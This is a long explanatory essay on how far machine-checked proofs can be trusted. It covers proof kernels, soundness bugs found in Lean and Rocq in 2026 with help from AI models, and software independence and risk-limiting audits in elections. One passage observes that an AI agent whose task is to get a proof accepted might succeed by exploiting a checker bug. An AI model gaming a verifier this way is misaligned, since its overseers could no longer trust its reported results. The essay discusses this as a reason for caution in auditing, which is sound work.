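The theorem holds even for a "compressor" that ignores the level and copies its input, so that C(d, ℓ) = d, paired with a "decompressor" that also copies its input, so that D(x) = x, because D(C(d, ℓ)) = D(d) = d. The theorem therefore does not establish that compressed data is smaller than the original, or that other programs can read it. It also does not specify what D does with data that C did not produce, such as a damaged or malicious file. The blog post calls decompression exactly the inverse of compression, but that would also require C(D(y), ℓ) = y, which the theorem does not establish.

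Although lean-zip does not merely copy its input, the round-trip theorem does not establish this. The project also proved other results, including some about the compression format.

Requiring the output to always be smaller would not work either. There are 256ⁿ possible files of n bytes and only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 shorter ones, so any program that shortened every file would turn two different files into the same one, and D could not recover both. Users want good compression of the files they typically have, which is much harder to state precisely.

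Baumann and colleagues ran into this difficulty throughout their work on PikeOS, and concluded that the real bottleneck in verifying large systems is specification, not proof. For example, the PikeOS manual describes a call that changes a program's priority and returns the old one. The manual does not mention that another program can interrupt the call and change the priority, in which case the returned value may not be what the reader expects. Whoever writes the formal specification has to notice this gap and decide what should happen.

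### The tools and the machine underneath

The overflow in the Lean runtime is the same kind of error as the binary-search bug. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. This is correct for unbounded integers, but the machine uses 64-bit ones. If n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program can then write far past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the bug. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to the time of the test, and a fix was awaiting approval when *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* appeared. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the bug, because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

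Proofs also often leave out memory limits. Verdi's server crashed if another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function then called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim-layer bugs, but the function came from proven code, and the proof didn't cover how much memory it needed. CompCert's model similarly assumes that a program's requests for memory never fail. In theory, a proven optimisation could therefore delete a program's check for running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

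They also describe an error in the hardware model used by a variant of CompCert for the KVX processor. The KVX has a special read instruction that returns zero if the address is invalid. The model included this behavior but treated more addresses as invalid than the hardware did. A program could therefore read an address just past the end of its data and get a leftover value instead of the zero expected under the model. The developers corrected the model.

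Proof tools can fail too. Two of the three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make the verification software accept an incorrect program, in one case because of incompatible libraries. These bugs were in the software around the prover. A soundness bug in the proof checker itself would be worse, but Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that someone would trigger one by accident without noticing anything wrong.

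### From a proof to a probability

People responsible for a critical system usually need to know how likely it is to fail, which a proof does not directly establish. Rushby (2007), in *What Use is Verified Software?*, points out that a system made of correct programs can fail if the properties used to judge them correct are inadequate. He also notes that a satisfactory system can contain incorrect programs if the rest of the system shields them from the circumstances in which they go wrong.

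Rushby's 2009 paper uses aircraft to show the size of the problem. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. If 100 different kinds of failure could bring down an aircraft, and none should be expected during the fleet's lifetime, each must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Random testing under realistic conditions can measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴. Rushby cites a calculation that testing to the level aircraft need could take 114,000 years.

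His solution builds on an idea of Bev Littlewood's. Call software perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability that it is. The chance that the program fails on a randomly chosen occasion is then

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

The first product is zero because perfect software does not fail. The second is largest if imperfect software always fails, in which case it equals the probability of imperfection. So the probability of failure is no greater than the probability of imperfection, and a proof is evidence that the probability of imperfection is small.

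Estimating the probability that a program is perfect is more useful when a system has two parts, such as a complex autopilot and a simple monitor that steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates, because situations that make one program fail may also make the other fail. Rushby and Littlewood showed that engineers can instead multiply the autopilot's probability of failure by the monitor's probability of imperfection, because whether the monitor is perfect does not vary from one situation to the next. If both probabilities are 10⁻⁴, the combined figure is 10⁻⁸.

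Rushby then asks what would justify a figure of 10⁻⁴ for a proven monitor. He considers wrong formal statements the greatest danger, followed by gaps in what the analysis covers and, far behind, flaws in the proof tools. He thinks an assessor could reasonably put the first two at around 10⁻⁴ each and the third at 10⁻⁵ or less, provided engineers have tested the software thoroughly and challenged the specification, for instance by trying to prove things that should follow from it. He leaves out the possibility that people misunderstood what the system needed to do, although he thinks this is the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He thinks such an error would undermine the case for the whole system, not just the software.

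Proof can also make test results easier to interpret. Rushby describes an analysis by Littlewood and David Wright of an assurance case (a structured argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use) based on both tests and proof. If a program passes a very hard set of tests, an assessor may suspect that the method for judging the answers is broken, so that more success leads to less confidence. Littlewood and Wright found that this paradox disappears when the proof supports the claim that the software is perfect. Their result requires a proof against the full specification, and a narrower proof, such as one showing the absence of crashes, is harder to fit into the calculation.

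The later record supports Rushby's ranking of the dangers better than his numbers. Most of the faults found in proven systems were in specifications or unproven code, and few were in proof tools. But Priya and colleagues found six faults in the specifications behind 169 unit proofs, or about one for every 28. Those specifications had not undergone all the challenges Rushby recommends, and a fault in one of them does not mean that the library fails. Even so, one in 28 is far higher than Rushby's one in 10,000, and anyone using his figure would need evidence that the challenges make that much difference.

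## Who checks the proof and the program that checked it?

Rushby's low figure for flaws in proof tools is reasonable only if people have grounds for trusting those tools. Most proofs about programs are too long to check by eye, so readers rely on the software that accepted them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that this would prevent program proofs from ever playing the role in software that ordinary proofs play in mathematics.

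### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They described a proof as a message that its author explains to colleagues, circulates as a draft and sends to a journal, where referees read it. Readers who accept it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and any of them may notice a mistake, though this can take years. In 1879, Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before another mathematician, Heawood, found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues held that mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors.

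They argued that program proofs go through none of this because the proofs "cannot really be read". Someone might get through one of the shorter ones with great effort, but nobody would want to discuss it, generalise it or build on it, so people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year that the paper made some excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He complained that it framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts with unrealistic hopes for it, though he admitted there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

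De Millo and colleagues were right that long formal proofs are impractical for people to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a September 2026 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, Anthropic has announced a formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without a break would need about 150 days to finish it.

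However, one of De Millo and colleagues' own examples suggests that people can gain confidence in a result without finding the error in a rival proof. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group produced a separate proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to think again. The story was meant to show that people put little trust in long calculations, but it also shows the value of repeating the work independently, which is much easier when a computer does it.

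### Reading the checker instead

People don't need to read a formal proof if they can trust the program that checks it, called the kernel, and the kernel can be short. Each step in a formal proof applies one rule from a fixed list, such as the rule that lets us conclude B from A and "A implies B". The kernel only has to confirm that each step fits its rule, which takes no insight. The software that searches for the proof, which may be an AI model, can be enormous and full of bugs, because a sound kernel will reject any bad step it produces. People can therefore read the kernel carefully and rely on it for every proof it checks.

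The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, turns this into a design rule. A proof tool should produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of a proof tool's documentation, describes two ways to isolate the part people have to trust. In the first, other code in the tool can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions, one for each kind of step. Isabelle, the tool behind the seL4 proof, works this way. In the second, the tool writes out the whole proof as data and a separate program checks it. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) work this way, which makes it easier for outsiders to recheck a proof with their own program.

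*A self-verifying theorem prover* describes a chain of 11 checkers. The first accepts only the most primitive steps, and is so simple that "the ordinary, social process can establish its soundness". Each later checker accepts kinds of steps that the previous one did not, so proofs become shorter and quicker to check. This answers De Millo and colleagues by their own standard, because people can read and discuss the first checker as mathematicians do a proof.

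Randy Pollack's 1990s paper "How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof" distinguishes checking that a file contains a proof from finding out what the file proves. It leaves the first task to a simple, trusted checker, or kernel, but a person has to do the second by reading the statement of the theorem.

### What a person still has to read

Mark Adams, who works on formalised mathematics, calls this kind of examination proof auditing. The auditor has to look at the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms the proof relies on, and the checker, including its version.

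The Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem, shows why each of these matters. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. If f is the rule and fᵏ means applying it k times, the formal statement is that for every n ≥ 1 there is a k such that fᵏ(n) = 1.

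Suppose someone stating the Collatz conjecture in Lean leaves out "n ≥ 1" and lets n be any natural number, which in Lean includes zero. Zero is even and half of zero is zero, so the sequence that starts at zero never reaches 1. Anyone could then disprove the statement in a few lines, and every sound kernel would accept the proof. The proof would be correct, but it would not disprove the actual conjecture, which covers only positive integers.

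The definitions can also be wrong while the statement looks right, because the statement refers to f only by name. If the definition of f subtracted one instead of adding it, the statement would look the same, but a sequence starting from 5 would run 14, 7, 20, 10, 5 and repeat forever. In a theorem about software, the definitions include the specification and the model of the machine, so they are most of what people have to read. The missing requirements in IronFleet and the faulty conditions in Amazon's library were errors of this kind.

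An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard ones. Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof used an option that let it rely on the output of compiled code. For one extreme input, a compiled text-handling function gave a different answer than its logical definition implied. This produced a contradiction, which in standard logic implies every statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. It had accepted the compiler's answer as an extra axiom, which would have appeared as a fourth entry in the printed list. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the problem within about three hours, and the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

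Finally, the auditor has to ask which checker accepted the proof. This seemed the least urgent of the four questions until recently, when AI models became able to look for soundness bugs on purpose. Monniaux and Boulmé's reassurance about such bugs applied only to proofs that trigger them by accident.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

In March 2026, researchers using Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. Lean's clean result was weak evidence that its kernel was sound. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so it gained no new power from the bug. The bug did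 not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The disproof was false, but it contained no steps marked as missing, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

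skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces long excerpts from Lean creator Leonardo de Moura's account of what went wrong. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it lacked a different check and so wrongly accepted what the proof had put there. The proof therefore depended on two unrelated bugs. A fix for Nanoda's bug was available a week before anyone reported Lean's, so the false disproof passed only an out-of-date version of Nanoda.

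It is unclear how one proof came to exploit both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. Either way, multiplying the two kernels' failure rates would understate the risk that both fail, as with Rushby's autopilot and monitor. Someone writing a proof can also deliberately search for an input that exploits bugs in both kernels.

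On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short example and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. But somebody had to notice the problem first, which took three days even though the proof supposedly settled a famous question. A false theorem about an obscure piece of software would probably have attracted less attention.

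In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a message to a security mailing list on 2 August, Brossard (2026) wrote that the bug affected versions up to 4.31.0 and that no stable release contained the fix. He also took Nanoda's acceptance of the proof to show that independent rechecking was not enough to protect against the flaw. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 contradict him on both points. According to the notes, version 4.32.2 was a stable release containing the fix, which implies that 4.32.1 was also vulnerable, and Nanoda "does not suffer from the same bug". The notes are the better source because they come from the developers who diagnosed the bug and issued the fix. Brossard was right that a second checker had failed to catch this proof, but an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have rejected it.

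Lean's developers then searched the kernel for related problems. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 changes, five of which fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs could affect people who used comparator without also running an external checker.

Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. In one, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later results depend on the order of the comparisons. In another, the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not determine whether the safeguard applied, although it should have rejected the proof. The third was in the runtime, where a 32-bit counter could overflow, as the sum did in the faulty binary search, and corrupt memory.

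That makes eight soundness bugs fixed in under two months. The table shows how three kernels handled four of them. The third kernel, lean4lean, is itself written in Lean.

| Bug | Official kernel | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchecked part of a definition** (July) | Affected | Unaffected, though older versions had a separate bug | Affected |
| **Order-dependent comparisons** (September) | Affected | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
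| **Skipped safeguard** (September) | Affected | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| **Overflowing counter** (September) | Affected | Unaffected, as it does not use Lean's runtime | Not reported |

The September release also added precautions. The kernel now checks the rules it generates from a definition, and rejects some malformed definitions that only the surrounding software used to catch. Lean also requires a recent version of the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results in rare cases. A kernel's own code may be short enough to read, but it still relies on other code that few auditors would think to examine.

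These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith. The July bug could be triggered only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the software that normally checks it, and the three September bugs all needed deliberately constructed input. Horowitz's theorem about Alaska's elections is therefore probably safe, and anyone with the files can recheck them with a corrected kernel. Proofs by AI agents, such as those for lean-zip, call for more caution. An agent whose task is to get a proof accepted can succeed by finding a bug in the checker, and an estimate of how often people run into such bugs by accident does not cover that case.

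### Smaller kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded to the false disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic questioning how much Lean and similar tools build into their kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in support for types and functions that refer to themselves, whereas in Isabelle, code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler rules and the kernel checks every step. A bug in that outside code may make the construction fail or produce an unintended definition, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

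The July bug supports Paulson's case, since it was in Lean's built-in handling of such types. But a small kernel takes more work, because everything has to be built from primitive rules, and it can be much slower at checking some proofs than a kernel that carries out computations directly. It also doesn't guarantee soundness. Paulson pointed out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and acknowledged that someone might find a "monstrous" one tomorrow.

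De Moura's answer is to have several kernels. The argument, in June slides from Lean (2026), is that "disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". After the July bug, he maintained that checking with an independent kernel still worked, because the false proof had needed a separate bug in each kernel. He added that users must keep both up to date.

Lean's Kernel Arena, a public website, tests this approach by running kernels on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, it listed 36 entries, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. Nine of them accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. Nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel rejected all 97. Rechecking also takes little processor time. The official kernel took about 34 minutes to check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest entry took about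 one minute.

These results are less reassuring than they look. Developers can download most of the invalid proofs and fix their kernels to reject them, so a perfect score shows resistance to known attacks. Some entries are variants of the same program, so there are fewer than 36 independent kernels. Even separate projects can share code. The July bug affected lean4lean because its author had carried over the official kernel's method of handling these definitions.

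This last problem suggests that Paulson's and de Moura's proposals work best together. The more complicated a kernel's job is, the more tempting it is to copy the difficult parts from an existing one, and a copy is likely to have the same bugs. A smaller kernel would be easier to write again from scratch.

The competition between kernels also resembles the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs could never have. They observed that mathematicians restate a theorem in their own terms, and that each new version strengthens the community's belief in it. People who write new kernels do something similar with the rules of Lean's logic and compare the results in public.

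No such competition exists for statements and definitions. Even if all 36 kernels were perfect, they would still accept the "disproof" of Collatz that starts from zero. Someone who understands the problem has to read what the theorem claims, which for a large program may mean a specification of thousands of lines. A machine-checked proof is only as credible as the audit of its statement and its checker. If only the author has read the specification, everyone else is still trusting the author about what the software does.

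## How can a result be checked without trusting the software that produced it?

Few voters will read a specification or run a proof checker, and supporters of a losing candidate have little reason to trust those who do. For each result, software independence is meant to give the public evidence that remains valid even if the counting software is faulty or malicious.

### Replacing all the software

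*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) defines a voting system as software-independent if people have a way to detect a wrong election outcome caused by faulty or altered software, even when nobody has noticed the problem in the software itself. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed the idea in 2006, while a federal committee was drafting new guidelines for US voting machines.

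To test a system, Rivest imagines an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software. A paperless touchscreen machine fails this test because the new software can show voters the candidate they chose while storing a vote for somebody else, and there is no other record to check against. New software in an optical scanner can also misreport the totals, but it cannot change the marks voters made on paper, so a hand count would expose the false totals.

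Rivest's adversary doesn't have to exist, because he uses it to stand for every error that programmers make and testers miss. There are probably many such errors. Appel and Stark (2020) expect 100 to 1,000 bugs per million lines of code in the software that voting machines contain, which can include a whole operating system. At that rate, the 50 million lines of Windows 7 would have between 5,000 and 50,000 bugs, though attackers could exploit only a small portion of them.

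Rivest accepts that a particular machine's software may be correct, but he argues that people cannot realistically convince themselves or anyone else that it is. He therefore recommends the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He considers it reasonable to ban software-dependent machines. If officials want to certify one anyway, he thinks the manufacturer should publish the source code and submit a formal proof of correctness, perhaps at level 6 or 7 (the highest) of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. The machine would also have to let people prove which software it was running, which Rivest said was impossible with the voting systems of the time.

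He distinguishes strong from weak software independence. With the strong form, officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again, for example by recounting paper ballots. People can also detect a wrong outcome under the weak form, but they cannot recover the right one.

Like auditability, software independence depends on what a system allows people to check, not on whether anyone checks it. One part of a system can lack it even if the rest has it. Rivest's example is an electronic poll book, the list that poll workers use to check voters in. If the poll book makes no paper record as each voter arrives, auditors have to trust its software when they compare the number of voters with the number of ballots.

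### What counts as detecting an error

Rivest's definition does not specify who has to be able to detect the error, or how likely they must be to succeed. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, rewrite it mathematically in several versions. One of the stronger versions requires an audit procedure *a* such that, for every replacement of the software, every possible set of votes *v* and every way the altered system could run on *v*, at least one of these holds:

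- the outcome is one that correct software could have produced from *v*
- *a* rejects the outcome with a probability greater than some fixed number p₀.

The number p₀ matters because a very poor audit can meet Rivest's wording. Jamroga and colleagues imagine auditors who tally all the ballot scans and then compare a single paper ballot, chosen at random, with its scan. Suppose the reported winner leads by 10% of the ballots. Switching a vote between the two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so malicious software would have to alter at least 5% of the scans to produce a false winner. If it altered exactly 5%, the audit would miss the fraud 95% of the time. The audit could still detect the fraud, which is all the definition literally requires, although Rivest added that detection should be sufficiently probable.

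An audit that rejected every election would also meet the original definition, since it would never miss an error. Jamroga and colleagues therefore measure both ε, the largest chance that the audit rejects a correct outcome, and δ, the largest chance that it accepts an incorrect one. Tossing a biased coin to decide whether to reject an outcome gives ε + δ = 1, so an audit is useful only if its sum is lower. An accurate recount of every ballot gives ε = δ = 0, provided the ballots are trustworthy.

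Under the formal definition, a system can be software independent and still require voters to trust officials. In one example, a trusted official counts the paper ballots in private, compares the result with the machine's total and raises an alarm if the two differ. This system is software independent because an honest official would notice if altered software changed the total. But a dishonest official could announce any result, and voters would have no way to find out. End-to-end verifiability, which some cryptographic voting systems aim for, is stricter because it lets voters and outsiders check the result without trusting officials.

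The check also needs to catch hardware errors. Sturton and colleagues' prototype, the touchscreen machine with model-checked circuits, runs no conventional software, but a fault in its circuits could still change votes without anyone noticing. The federal guidelines adopted in 2021 cover hardware errors as well as software errors.

### Proof, duplicate records or paper

The federal committee recommended software independence as a requirement in 2007, but the agency responsible for the guidelines asked it to look for alternatives. The working group behind NIST's 2010 report compared several but did not agree on one. Its members disagreed about how much risk was acceptable and whether voters needed to be able to check the records of their votes directly.

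One alternative was software assurance, which meant doing whatever was needed to earn everybody's trust in the software. The report warned that this might be impossible, because nobody can force people to trust something. Evidence strong enough to satisfy computer scientists would require expensive changes to how manufacturers develop voting systems, and existing machines could no longer be certified. The report also stated that an assurance case should cover the whole voting system, of which software is only one part.

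Another approach was independent verification, in which two separate devices each record every vote and officials compare the records. The idea comes from accounting, where requiring two people to approve a payment makes fraud harder. Some election officials liked that it does not require paper. But two manufacturers might unknowingly use the same faulty software library, much as two of Lean's kernels shared a bug because one had copied the other's method. An ordinary observer would also struggle to judge whether the devices were independent enough.

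The working group regarded paper as the only established way to achieve software independence. End-to-end cryptography was the one promising alternative. The strongest objection to paper concerned disability. Many blind voters cannot read a paper ballot, and people without the use of their hands may be unable to handle one. Paperless touchscreen machines could offer audio, large text and a choice of controls. Disability advocates had already seen disputes over the accessibility rules in the existing guidelines and doubted that a new paper requirement would produce machines disabled voters could use.

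One compromise, giving each polling place a single accessible paperless machine, left many disabled voters feeling segregated. Another proposal was to print a paper record for only a random sample of voters. According to the report, this would not make the paper accessible and would only prevent other voters from checking their votes too.

Some election officials objected for a different reason. They pointed out that voters had long handed over paper ballots without direct assurance that nobody would later alter or miscount them. Demanding much stronger protection from electronic machines seemed to them a double standard, and they doubted that the added protection was worth the cost.

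Many computer scientists replied that paper is easier to observe. An election has to convince the losers that they lost, and most people can follow a hand count without trusting experts. This is a good answer to the officials' charge of a double standard only where observers can watch the ballots from the polling place to the count.

### A machine built to be proven

The voting machine prototype that Sturton and colleagues published in 2009 shows what the alternative to paper would involve. They first chose the properties they wanted to prove, then designed the machine to make the proofs manageable. Ten of the properties describe the machine as a whole. For example, once a voter casts a ballot, the selections must not change until a poll worker resets the machine for the next voter.

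Their testing relied on choices in one contest never affecting another. To prove this, they took two copies of the circuit's mathematical description and gave both the same existing selections in one contest, the same active contest and the same button press, while letting everything else differ. They then used a solver to check whether the next selections in that contest could ever differ between the copies. The solver found no such case, so nothing else in the machine could influence those selections.

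The team left out many features to make these proofs possible. Voters could not write in a candidate or review all their choices before casting a ballot. The machine also had no audio, high-contrast display or support for other languages, so it lacked much of what had made touchscreens attractive to disabled voters. The team thought some of these features, such as other languages, would be fairly easy to add and verify. The prototype also kept votes in temporary memory, and the team still had to build and verify the part that would save them permanently.

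Even a finished version would not have met all of Rivest's conditions, because voters cannot tell from the proofs which circuit is inside the machine they are using. Sturton and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary voters would have to trust complex technology to confirm that the machine had recorded their votes correctly, and recommended combining their methods with independent checks.

However, they called a provably correct machine "certainly necessary" for a secure voting system, which contradicts Rivest. Rivest is right if the goal is to find out who won from paper that voters marked themselves, since a hand count works whatever the scanner did. The case for proof is better when an error affects voters before there is anything to count. For example, a machine might swap the descriptions of "yes" and "no" on a proposal to borrow money. A voter who believed the screen would approve a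 record of the wrong choice, and no later count could recover the right one. Rivest's definition deliberately excludes such problems.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

David Wagner, one of the prototype's designers, later worked with the statistician Philip Stark on what they called evidence-based elections. They argued that officials should find the correct winner and give the public convincing evidence that they have done so, or admit that they cannot. A full hand count of well-kept ballots would provide that evidence but takes a lot of work. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe how a risk-limiting audit can usually provide strong evidence from a small random sample.

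Officials first need to establish that the ballots are complete and that nobody has tampered with them. They compile a manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each box or batch, and compare its total with the number of ballots in the results. In a comparison audit, the most efficient kind, they also need the voting system's record of how it read each ballot. Observers can tally these records to check whether they produce the announced result. If they apply the correct rules, this can reveal an error like Oakland's misconfigured count in 2022.

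Next, people choose the sample in public. They might roll dice to get a string of digits and enter it into a published program that turns it into a list of ballot numbers. Nobody can predict the list before the dice land, so a cheat cannot know which ballots will be checked. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. If the first three batches contain 230, 312 and 280 ballots and the program picks number 254, officials fetch the 24th ballot in the second batch.

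Auditors then read each selected ballot by eye. In Colorado, the Secretary of State assigns the random ballots, and county staff find them and enter the votes they see (Boulder County, 2024). State software compares these entries with the machine's records, and staff work with the state to resolve any discrepancies. A county may have to examine more ballots even if its own sample showed no discrepancies, because the audit covers the whole state.

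The state's audit software is less of a worry than the voting software because its job is simple and its inputs can be public. Anyone who distrusts it can write their own version, and Lindeman and Stark designed their methods so that observers could do the arithmetic by hand.

The audit stops if the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner. Otherwise the auditors keep drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot, in which case the full hand count replaces the original result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop without a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a 5% risk limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. This does not mean that 5% of audited results are wrong, as people often assume. An audit cannot overturn a correct outcome unless someone makes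 a mistake in the full hand count.

### How many ballots are enough

Suppose there are two candidates, every ballot has a valid vote, and the reported result is 55% to 45%. The margin m, the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots, is 0.1. For the outcome to be wrong, the machine must have misread at least 5% of the ballots in the winner's favour, as in the example of the altered scans. The chance that a random ballot is not one of these is at most 0.95, so the chance that n random ballots include none of them is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

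An audit that stopped after 59 perfect matches, and otherwise counted everything, would therefore have a 5% risk limit. But scanners sometimes misread a faint mark, and a full count for each such error would be wasteful. Lindeman and Stark's rule starts with a slightly larger sample so that it can tolerate a few errors. For a risk limit α, an audit that finds no errors can stop once

n ≥ 2γ ln(1/α) / m,

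where γ is 1.03905. At α = 0.1, the numerator is 4.785, which they round to 4.8. At α = 0.05, it is 6.225, so a 10% margin requires 63 ballots.

Errors that favoured the reported winner increase the number of ballots the auditors must check. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner but the voter had marked two candidates, the machine overstated the margin by one vote, and the auditors need 14 more ballots at a 10% margin. If the paper shows a vote for the loser, the machine overstated the margin by two votes, and they need 70 more. Two-vote errors should be very rare in a working scanner, so finding one is a much stronger warning than finding a one-vote error.

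When a voting system cannot report how it read individual ballots, or officials cannot match those records to the paper, auditors can use ballot polling, which resembles an opinion poll of the ballots. Lindeman, Stark and Yates's *BRAVO* describes this method. In a simple version, the auditors keep a running score T that starts at 1. If the reported result is 55% to 45%, they multiply T by 1.1 (twice 0.55) for each ballot that shows a vote for the reported winner, and by 0.9 (twice 0.45) for each vote for the loser. They stop when T reaches 20.

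The risk limit follows from the odds in a fair game. If the candidates were really tied, each ballot would be as likely to multiply T by 1.1 as by 0.9. Those average exactly 1, so T would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so a tied election has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even lower.

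If the reported shares are right, T reaches 20 after about 608 ballots on average. Lindeman and Stark expect a slightly different version to take 480 ballots at a 10% risk limit. The table shows how a closer election affects both methods.

| Reported result | Margin | Comparison audit with no errors | Ballot polling, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 10% | 63 ballots | about 608 ballots |
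| 50.5% to 49.5% | 1% | 623 ballots | about 60,000 ballots |

A polling audit needs roughly 2 ln(1/α)/m² ballots, where α is the risk limit and m is the margin. If the margin shrinks to a tenth of its size, polling needs a hundred times as many ballots, while a comparison audit needs ten times as many. Polling is more sensitive to the margin because the sample contains many votes for the loser even when the count is perfect, and the auditors have to tell a narrow lead from chance. In a comparison audit, a vote for the loser raises no doubt as long as the machine also recorded it for the loser.

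The number of ballots auditors need to poll hardly depends on the total cast, unless that total is small. Barack Obama won 61.1% of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his victory at a 10% risk limit by polling about 97 of them.

One comparison audit covered the 2011 election for mayor of Merced, California, where the margin was 194 votes. The county's voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so officials scanned all 7,120 ballots again and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, interpreted the images with his own software. His totals differed slightly from the official ones but gave the same winner. Four people contributed two digits each to choose the sample. Auditors examined 198 ballots, and all of them matched Wang's records, which confirmed the mayor's election at a 10% risk limit. The auditors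 didn't have to trust Wang's software or the county's, because they had checked Wang's readings against the paper ballots.

### When the paper is wrong

A risk-limiting audit protects only against differences between the reported outcome and the result of an accurate full hand count of the ballots (Verified Voting, *City of Fairfax, VA*, 2020). If the ballots themselves are wrong, the audit will tend to confirm the wrong winner.

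This is a particular danger with machines that print a ballot for the voter. Rivest assumed that enough voters would notice a misprint, and said more voter education might be needed if they did not. In the 2020 study *Can voters detect malicious manipulation of ballot marking devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a realistic polling place for 241 participants and altered the machines so that every printout contained an error. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over their printouts, and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Detection improved when participants were asked to check their ballots or given a written list of whom to vote for, but perhaps not enough to protect a close election.

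If a machine switched 1% of the votes cast by 10,000 voters, the margin would move by 200 votes, or two percentage points, and at that rate about seven people would complain. Poll workers would have to decide whether the machine had misprinted seven ballots or seven people had pressed the wrong button, and a voter has no way to prove which it was. Jamroga and colleagues argue that detecting an error should include being able to show others that it happened, which a voter with a misprinted ballot often cannot do.

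Lindeman and Stark therefore regard hand-marked ballots as the best audit trail. These ballots don't help people who cannot mark or read paper, so disability advocates' objection remains. Combining hand-marked ballots with printing machines limits the damage if few people use the machines, but it leaves the voters who have no other choice with the weakest evidence.

Custody of the ballots matters just as much, because anyone who can replace ballots in storage can make the paper agree with a false result. Lindeman and Stark want officials to check that the ballots are complete and unaltered before sampling any of them, and warn that without convincing evidence of this, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". A seal on a ballot box is useful only if someone records its condition at the polling place and checks it against that record when the box is opened.

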